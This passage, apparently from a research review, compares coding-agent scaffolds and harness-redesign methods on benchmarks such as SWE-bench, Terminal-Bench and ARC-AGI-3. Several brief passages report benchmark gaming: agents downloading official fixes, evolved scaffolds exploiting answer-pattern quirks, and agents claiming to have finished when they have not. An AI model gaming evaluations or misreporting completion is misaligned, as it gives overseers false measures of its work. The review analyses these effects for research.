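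The task-specific subagents helped most. Hu and colleagues think this is because the subagents made the agent run a sensible number of experiments on the original program. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data files, mini-SWE-agent ran 133 experiments and passed 25% of the tests, while NanoHarness ran 43 and passed 68%. On a calendar program, mini-SWE-agent ran only 3 experiments and passed 62%, while NanoHarness ran 45 and passed 75%.

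These subagents contain advice for this particular benchmark, and general subagents with the same machinery made the results worse, so the advice may matter more than the delegation. Hu and colleagues didn't test this directly by putting the same advice in mini-SWE-agent's prompt. Their skills come closest, since they are text that covers some of the same topics, but the model has to decide to load them.

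Context compression cut prompt tokens by more than half but lowered both scores. Hu and colleagues think it removed requirements and debugging details that the agent still needed. The agent also took 41% fewer steps with Qwen and 62% fewer with DeepSeek.

Compressing the history is more useful when it would otherwise not fit in the context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one scaffold on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a window of 20,480 tokens. One configuration solved 72 tasks and the other 43. With a wide window, the two gave similar results on that benchmark. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tried five ways of managing the history with windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most of the benefit came from preventing runs from ending early when the window filled up, and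 this benefit shrank as the window grew.

Fan and colleagues also tested Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3 with and without a to-do list. The list raised both accuracy and cost for the weaker models, because it kept them working long enough to try an edit. For the stronger models, it left accuracy about the same and lowered cost by reducing repeated checks after an edit. On ProgramBench, by contrast, the list raised the cost of strong models, possibly because checks are often redundant after a small bug fix but necessary for a program with thousands of untested lines.

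The effect of separate file tools similarly depended on the model. Models that were poor at using the command line did better with the tools, while models that were good at it worked well with the command line alone, at a much lower cost.

### What METR's percentages mean

In February 2026, METR tested whether using Claude Code and Codex would raise its estimates of models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with a ReAct loop and GPT-5 with its own scaffold, Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one subagent suggests a strategy, several propose actions and several more rate them. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

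Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5. Each sample imitates repeating the experiment with a different selection of tasks. A program draws tasks at random from those already tested, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates both scaffolds' time horizons.

The 50.7% therefore means that the data favour neither scaffold. It is not a success rate or the share of tasks on which Claude Code did better. The 14.5% leans towards Triframe, which did better in the other 85.5% of samples, but a difference is usually considered significant only if the figure is below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

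Neither percentage gives the size of the difference. Two scaffolds with very uncertain time horizons could split the samples evenly, so these results don't prove that the scaffolds are equally good. METR concludes only that the products don't make a huge difference for these two models. It had not found major improvements in earlier checks on other Anthropic and OpenAI models either.

METR gave both scaffolds the same budget, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Because Claude Code's score was still rising near the limit, METR reran it with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. The products may still have been at a disadvantage, since their developers built them for programmers who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though there was no user to reply.

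A plan caused one of the failures METR describes. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests the model may be reluctant to uncheck completed items.

### Changing the scaffold or running it again

METR's comparison shows how hard it is to separate a small scaffold effect from chance. To address this, Liu and Han reran the same agent unchanged and checked whether a new scaffold altered the results more than the rerun did. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on two sets of SWE-bench Verified tasks, the 45 hardest and 447 others. They cut off internet access because in early runs 71% of the attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix.

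On the hard tasks, a rerun flipped the outcome between pass and fail on 13% of tasks in the median case. Changing the scaffold also flipped 13%, and changing the model flipped 26%. Each scaffold did best with some of the models. On the larger set, which four models attempted, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better with Claude Code than with two other agents, even though the same company makes both the model and Claude Code. It solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On 391 of the easier tasks, Claude Code led by about two points, which was not statistically significant.

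Some combinations of model and scaffold showed larger differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points ahead on the larger set. Testing the scaffolds with only one of these models would therefore mislead a developer about the other.

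### Similar pass rates, very different bills

Vats and Golev (2026), in the ICML workshop paper *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared the open-source scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. They ran each scaffold once with Qwen 3.6 Plus and once with MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, the scaffolds' pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks.

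With Qwen, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1,147,740 against 28,142), although they took a similar number of turns (22 and 18 on average). OpenHands-SDK used 841,201 tokens per solved task.

The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's total is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn. That is less than the 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions that even mini-SWE-agent sends with every step, before any history. Goose's counter may therefore leave out text that the model reread, while the OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK totals include it. The totals may not measure the same thing, although Vats and Golev regard the ratio as robust because every scaffold reports one.

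Liu and Han provide a better estimate because they calculated costs from the tokens used in each run and the developer's prices. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost 3 to 4 times as much. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code solved 41 tasks in 90 attempts at 4.28 yuan per solved task, and OpenCode solved 36 at 1.36 yuan each.

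A scaffold with a shorter prompt doesn't always use fewer tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task and Claude Code took 104. Mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because its longer history outweighed its shorter prompt.

### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

Better models might need less help, which would make the gains from scaffolds shrink over time. The clearest support comes from SWE-bench Verified. *Beyond the Model* lists leaderboard results in which a fuller scaffold and mini-SWE-agent used the same model. The last column of the table gives each gain as a share of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed.

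| Scaffold | Model | mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Gain as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 12% |
| "Tools" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 22% |
| "Tools" | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 21% |
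| "Tools" | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 17% |

All three gains shrink when measured in points. The "Tools" entry removed almost as large a share of the remaining failures with Claude 4 Sonnet as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the decline in its point gain reflects the smaller number of tasks left to solve. Figures in the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) show a similar decline for developers' own scaffolds, which beat mini-SWE-agent by 10.9 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 2.0 with Gemini 3 Pro.

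The gap for Qwen on SWE-bench Pro narrows from 6.00 to 2.67 points, but this could be chance. If two runs there disagree on 13% of tasks, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, a gap measured on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, and the change between two such gaps has a standard error of about 3. The gap declines steadily across the models in between, which makes a real trend more likely, but the DeepSeek results don't show one.

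Hu and colleagues also ran their models with reasoning turned off, which may have made the fuller scaffold look more useful. When Liu and Han turned reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B, mini-SWE-agent lost 11 points, while Claude Code and OpenCode gained 2.2 and 3.4. Their test covered one model on 45 tasks, but it suggests that a fuller scaffold can partly replace written reasoning.

*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark of 82 research tasks that are easy for researchers but hard for agents, such as noticing fabricated data in a manuscript. With Claude Opus 4.7, mini-SWE-agent solved 68.3% of the tasks, the open-source Hermes Agent 64.6% and Claude Code 62.2%. With the weaker MiniMax-M2.7, all three solved between 56% and 58%. Wang, Lv and colleagues conclude that elaborate scaffolds can hold back highly capable models.

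However, mini-SWE-agent beat Claude Code by only five tasks with Opus 4.7. It also led with the three other models that ran in both scaffolds, by 5.1 points with Kimi K2.6, 3.5 with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 0.7 with MiniMax-M2.7. The minimal agent may suit these tasks slightly better, whatever the model.

The prompt can account for some of what looks like a scaffold effect. In *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents hours to improve working but slow code, and scored the results from 0 to 1. Models in mini-SWE-agent tended to submit too early, so the researchers rewrote its prompt to tell the model to keep optimising and not to submit the first version that passes, much like OpenAI's reminder to keep going. Compared with the default scaffold, mini-SWE-agent with the new prompt raised the scores of two weaker models, MiMo-V2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 0.20 and 0.13, and lowered GPT-5.4's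 by 0.03.

That fits the idea that weaker models gain more, but the other scaffolds kept their own prompts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the scaffold. Persistence also costs money. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.64 at $2.05 per attempt with the rewritten prompt, and 0.21 at $0.40 in a lighter scaffold.

The main evidence against a general decline comes from ProgramBench and GitTaskBench, where stronger models gained more from OpenCode, and from Starace's GAIA experiment, where the gains did not shrink steadily with capability.

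### Four answers from one experiment

The trend can also depend on how researchers measure the gain. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested five scaffolds on four models small enough for one consumer graphics card, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. The agents did 18 office-style tasks, and a program scored the files they produced from 0 to 1. Mingbird, the researchers' own scaffold, had the highest average score at every model size. The table gives four measures of the scaffold's effect.

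| Measure | 0.75B | 1.9B | 3.7B | 4.7B | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scaffold minus worst | 0.653 | 0.601 | 0.791 | 0.782 | Up, but could be chance |
| The same without mini-SWE-agent | 0.533 | 0.286 | 0.791 | 0.318 | Flat |
| Mingbird minus Goose | 0.523 | 0.246 | 0.482 | 0.262 | Down, but could be chance |
| Mingbird minus its best rival | 0.461 | 0.246 | −0.061 | 0.071 | Down |

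Three features of the experiment produce these conflicting trends. Mini-SWE-agent scored close to zero with the smallest models and only 0.150 with the largest, because the models kept failing to write commands in the format it requires. Its gap to the other scaffolds therefore widened as they improved. At 4.7 billion parameters, Mingbird and Goose both got full marks on eight tasks, which left less room for a difference. The 3.7-billion model comes from a different family, so the peak there may have nothing to do with size.

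Only the decline in the last row is unlikely to be due to chance, and it reflects a change in the rivals. The best rival scored 0.186 with the smallest model and 0.893 with the largest, while Mingbird had less room to improve. A study that compared a new scaffold only with the current best would conclude that scaffolds matter less for larger models, even though the gap between the best and worst scaffolds stayed wide.

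For very small models, the useful machinery is simple. Mingbird's central idea was a set of six checks that stop the agent from claiming it has finished when it hasn't, but removing them all had no clear effect at any model size. Removing a rule that blocks repeated tool calls lowered the smallest model's average by 0.411. In another scaffold, the same model tried to list a directory 274 times, getting the same error each time, until its context window was full. Strong models rarely need such a rule, so this kind of gain probably shrinks as models become more capable.

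In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 problems in SWE-bench Pro, many of which had tests that could reject correct solutions. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining problems, and Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent solves 97.5%. A better scaffold could add at most 0.6 points to the first score, so a tiny gain on this benchmark is no evidence about how much scaffolds help on longer and harder tasks.

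## Equal budgets: redesigning the scaffold against simply trying again

The natural comparison for a scaffold that uses five times as much computation as a plain agent is the plain agent run five times. Most of the experiments described so far did not include that comparison. Researchers have made it directly for tree search and for a newer kind of system in which a model rewrites the scaffold between rounds of attempts.

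### Best-of-n against beam search and tree search

In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), researchers tested four ways of using extra computation on 165 questions from GAIA, the set of assistant questions that Starace also used. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 and wrote code to call its tools. Every method sampled four candidates at a time:

- Best-of-n completes four independent runs and chooses one.
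- Step-wise best-of-n proposes four versions of each step, chooses one and never goes back.
- Beam search keeps the two best unfinished runs at every step and extends both.
- The tree search, called DVTS, runs a separate beam search in each of several subtrees, which keeps the branches different from one another.

A language model acted as the judge. It either scored each candidate separately or compared all of them and picked one.

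| Method | Judge compares candidates | Judge scores each separately |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, one run | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Best-of-n | 63.0% | 59.4% |
| Step-wise best-of-n | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Beam search | 57.0% | 53.9% |
| Tree search | 55.8% | 50.9% |

With the better judge, best-of-n answered 12 more questions correctly than the plain agent, while tree search only matched the plain agent. This fits the earlier finding that a judge's errors compound over a search. The searches had plenty of computation. If beam search proposed four continuations for each of its two unfinished runs, as the paper describes, it generated about twice as many steps as best-of-n.

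Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so even the lead over tree search isn't certain. At least one of four GPT-4.1 runs was right on 69% of the questions, so best-of-n with the judge achieved a little over half the gain possible with a perfect checker.

### A loop that edits its own scaffold

Extra computation can also go into improving the scaffold itself, which the agent then reuses on every task. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, automated this for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as recovering a damaged database or compiling a large program. Their system, AHE, uses the same model in every role and repeats four steps:

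1. The agent attempts every task at least twice with the current scaffold.
2. A "debugger" reads the logs and reports why each task succeeded or failed.
3. An "evolve agent" reads the reports and edits the scaffold's files. It can change the system prompt, the tools, the long-term memory and the middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps. With each edit, it lists the tasks that the edit should fix and those it might break.
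4. After the next round of attempts, the program compares these predictions with the results and undoes edits that failed.

The starting scaffold had only a command line. Ten rounds with GPT-5.4 took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex. Lin and colleagues then added one evolved component at a time to the starting scaffold.

| Evolved component added | Tasks solved | Change in points |
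|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The memory holds 12 lessons about borderline cases, such as leaving a margin on performance targets. The new command-line tool shows hints from files near each command, and the middleware makes the agent check its work once more before it finishes. The system prompt contains 79 lines of general working rules. Lin and colleagues conclude that concrete structure carries over but written strategy of this kind does not.

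A loss of 2.3 points, or about two tasks, is weak evidence for that conclusion. The most useful component, the memory, is also text that the model reads, so the test is evidence against general advice rather than against written instructions. The loop also developed the prompt alongside the other three components, and some of the prompt's rules depend on them.

The three useful components gained a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but the whole scaffold gained only 7.3, because several parts pushed the agent to recheck its work and the repeated checks used up its turns. The evolve agent was fairly good at predicting which tasks an edit would fix (34% of its predictions were right, against 7% for random guesses), but it foresaw only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke.

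The larger problem is that AHE used the results of the 89 tasks, kept the version that did best on them and reported its success rate on the same tasks. Other models also gained 5 to 10 points with the finished scaffold, but only on those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which the loop hadn't used, the finished scaffold solved 75.6% and the starting one 75.2%, though the finished one used 12% fewer tokens. The ten rounds took at least 1,780 attempts, and Lin and colleagues didn't test how well the starting scaffold would do with the same number.

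### Four ways to use five rounds

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran that comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision that repairs 28 of the 89 tasks. They gave each of four methods five rounds, starting from AHE's command-line scaffold:

- Parallel sampling is best-of-n with five attempts per task.
- Sequential refinement also makes five attempts, but from the second attempt on, the agent reads a summary of the previous one.
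- Harness evolution is AHE's loop with one attempt per task in each round. All tasks share the scaffold.
- Harness scaling edits a separate scaffold for each task after every attempt, so the result is of no use for other tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini were each tested in two versions of the experiment. In the first, the agent got no test results. The model had to choose which of its parallel attempts to submit, while the sequential methods submitted their last attempt.

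In the second version, every method could use the benchmark's hidden tests, both as feedback after an attempt and to choose which attempt to submit. The figures with tests therefore measure how many tasks a method solves at least once in five attempts. Such tests aren't available in real use. Someone who asks an agent to recover a damaged database has no script to check that the right records came back. A programmer may have a test suite, but it often doesn't cover the behaviour the agent is supposed to add, and tests the agent writes can repeat its mistakes.

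| Method | Without tests | With tests, at least one success in five |
|---|---|---|
| One direct run | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, parallel sampling raised the score of all three models, by 3.5 to 4.8 points. On average, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single direct run, and with GPT-5.4 it lowered the score from 75.3% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noisy feedback, because the model had to work out from its own logs which attempts had failed. Each average has a standard error of up to 2 points, so parallel sampling's lead over harness evolution could be chance, but the results show no sign that redesigning the scaffold helped.

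With tests, rerunning the starting scaffold solved more tasks than evolving it did. Since five attempts with the starting scaffold solved only 82.0% of tasks, the models must almost never solve some tasks, and harness evolution didn't change that. A single run with the evolved scaffold solved 69.7%, 2.1 points more than a direct run. Wang and colleagues also compare this figure with the 82.0% for parallel sampling, but the two aren't equivalent because the 82.0% counts any success among five attempts.

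The best method with tests was sequential refinement, in which the agent can read what went wrong and try something else. Harness scaling came within 1.5 points of it, little more than one task. With ten rounds and Claude Opus 4.6, harness scaling led by about the same margin, 94.4% to 93.1%. Editing a scaffold for one task and telling the agent about its last failure seem about equally useful here, perhaps because they do much the same thing. In one task, the edits recorded the exact version of a program to install, and in another, they recorded which fields of a dataset to count and the correct code for counting them.

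### New tasks

Harness evolution could still be worthwhile if the scaffold it produces works on tasks it wasn't built on. Making five attempts takes five times as much compute on every future task, while a good shared scaffold adds little after the first search.

Wang and colleagues tested this by running harness evolution on 45 of the tasks, with their tests, and using 10 others to choose the best version. On the remaining 34 tasks, the evolved scaffold gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, gained nothing with GPT-5.4 and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average was 63.2% before and after. Ten rounds with Opus also brought no improvement (63.3% before and 63.0% after).

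This evidence is weaker than it looks. With 34 tasks, a true gain of five points could go unnoticed, and ten tasks are very few for choosing between versions. The loop also ran for half as many rounds as in the original paper, with fewer attempts per task. Wang and colleagues switched off a component that collects ideas from outside sources, because it might import solutions already fitted to the benchmark.

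Testing a scaffold on unseen tasks from the same benchmark can also make it look better than it is. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined 21 cases in which automatic redesign had clearly raised a score. They gave the starting scaffold as much computation as the redesigned one, and removed the redesigned scaffold's rules that exploited quirks of the benchmark. On average, such rules accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. An agent and a human reviewer decided what counted as a quirk, so the shares partly depend on their judgement.

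The LiveMath benchmark consists of multiple-choice mathematics questions. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the redesign, one option was that another option was right but a stronger result could be proven, and this option was always correct. AHE and two other systems found the pattern. With one small model, the redesigned scaffold correctly answered all 53 unseen questions that had this option, but only 22 of the 71 without it. On ALFWorld, some redesigned scaffolds solved every game used for the redesign without calling the model, much like Chen and Chen's fixed script.

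Other groups have found more convincing gains on new tasks. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let three models redesign a scaffold using 20 bug reports in each of eight programming languages and tested it on 50 others. The new scaffold beat the starting one in most of the 24 combinations of model and language. The gains came from preventing avoidable mistakes, such as submitting code that doesn't compile or editing a test file. If a model edits a test file, the benchmark's own changes to that file fail to apply, and even a correct fix scores zero. There was almost no gain in Python, where the models already avoided these mistakes, or with GPT-5-mini, which rarely made them in any language.

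A redesign of this kind makes an agent more reliable on tasks it can already solve. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Elicitation or Expansion?* on LawBench, where a model predicts the charges in a legal case. A redesigned scaffold raised a small model's single-attempt success rate by 25 points over the old one. With 64 attempts and only one success needed, its lead shrank to 3 points. A user who gets one answer and can't check it would still prefer the new scaffold.

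*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest transfer results so far. The team built their scaffolds from runs on 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, then froze them and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They tested three models in two scaffolds each, and all six combinations improved, by 1.1 to 5.6 points, which is unlikely to be chance. The best combination, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in DeepSeek's own scaffold, rose from 89.9% to 95.5%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% in a simple scaffold. Each addition to a scaffold takes effect in a particular situation, such as when the agent is about to finish, and directs the agent back to the task's requirements. But the main comparisons are with the starting scaffold and rival redesign methods, so it remains open whether retries with the same computation would have done as well.

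*Self-Harness* (2026) earlier reported larger gains, but Xia and colleagues point out that the system used feedback from the held-out tasks to select its edits. On those tasks, which came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, GLM-5's score rose from 42.9% to 57.1%.

### Two sets of long games

Wang and colleagues then looked for tasks on which redesign would do better, and found them in games. The first set, ARC-AGI-3, has 25 public games in which the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal without being told. The score rewards efficiency as well as success. To score a level, the number of actions a human needs is divided by the number the agent used, and the result is squared, with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a human scores 0.25. Later levels count for more in a game's overall score.

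Each method could take up to 2,000 actions per game. The main baseline was sequential refinement in VISTA, a scaffold for visual games, with memory switched off. In the other versions, the agent could edit parts of its scaffold at any time. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex, fixed | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA without memory, fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
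| VISTA, agent edits its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA, agent also writes tools, skills and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

For both models, the scores in the last row are about 80% higher than with the fixed version of VISTA, a gain of 34 points for Opus and 17 for Terra. The gain came largely from small programs that the agents wrote for themselves. In one game, the player has to match symbols that may be rotated or mirrored. With memory alone, Terra misread the symbols, tried combinations one after another and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols in every orientation and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

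The second set comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark by ByteDance's Seed team with 134 tasks, each with at least 12 hours of work for an agent. Wang and colleagues used the five of its eight games in which the agent writes a program to play the game, such as NetHack or a theme-park simulation. The agent can submit its program at any time and get a score. Both methods had 12 hours and started from Claude Code or Codex. Under harness scaling, a second agent revised the scaffold after every three submissions or two hours, whichever came first.

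Harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, an average relative gain of 11%. It scored higher in seven of the ten combinations of game and model. One game accounts for more than half of each model's gain (NetHack for Opus and the theme park for GPT-5.4), and each figure averages only two runs.

### Headroom, unfamiliar rules and feedback

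Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast with Terminal-Bench to the games' greater room for improvement, unfamiliar rules, and frequent, detailed feedback.

Simple arithmetic supports the first reason. Suppose an agent solves a share $p$ of the tasks, and a new scaffold fixes a share $r$ of its failures but breaks a share $q$ of its successes. Xia and colleagues give the net change as

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,q.$$

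Suppose a scaffold turns 5% of an agent's successes into failures. If the agent starts at a 50% success rate, the scaffold must fix 5% of its failures to break even. If the agent starts at 90%, the scaffold must fix 45%. An agent needs room to improve, but the amount of room doesn't predict the size of the gain. GPT-5.4 mini solved under 60% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, yet harness evolution barely helped it. Claude Opus 4.8 had about as much room on the EdgeBench games as on ARC-AGI-3, but gained 6 points on the games and 34 on ARC-AGI-3.

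Unfamiliar rules fit the results better. The ARC-AGI-3 games were invented for the benchmark, while NetHack dates from 1987 and probably appears often in models' training data. Feedback is also a plausible explanation, since a game responds to every action and a Terminal-Bench attempt ends in a single pass or fail. But a fixed scaffold receives the same feedback. In the original EdgeBench experiments, which involved no scaffold redesign, agents that kept building on their experience did better than agents that restarted independently.

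The experiments can't separate these reasons, because the models, the starting scaffold and the way of editing it all changed along with the tasks. The method also changed, since only harness scaling was tried on the games, and it had already roughly matched sequential refinement on Terminal-Bench. Nobody tested whether a scaffold developed on some games helps with others.

Part of the 80% on ARC-AGI-3 may also come from the ability to write code, which a fixed scaffold could offer too. According to Wang and colleagues, VISTA with memory alone gave the agent no way to analyse the picture with a program. The agent on Terminal-Bench had a command line from the start, so it could write any program without editing its scaffold. Claude Code, a coding product, scored only 44.3, which counts against this explanation if the agent could run code there. Running a fixed version of VISTA with a code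 tool would test this.

The budgets on ARC-AGI-3 were also equal only in game actions, because the benchmark doesn't count thinking or inspection. Opus made 169 calls per game to read, write or run parts of its scaffold when it could edit everything, compared with 24 when it could edit only its memory. On EdgeBench, where editing used up part of the same 12 hours, the gain was much smaller.

Some of the advantage may disappear with better models. VISTA's developers report that the version in which the agent edits only its memory got perfect scores on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5.
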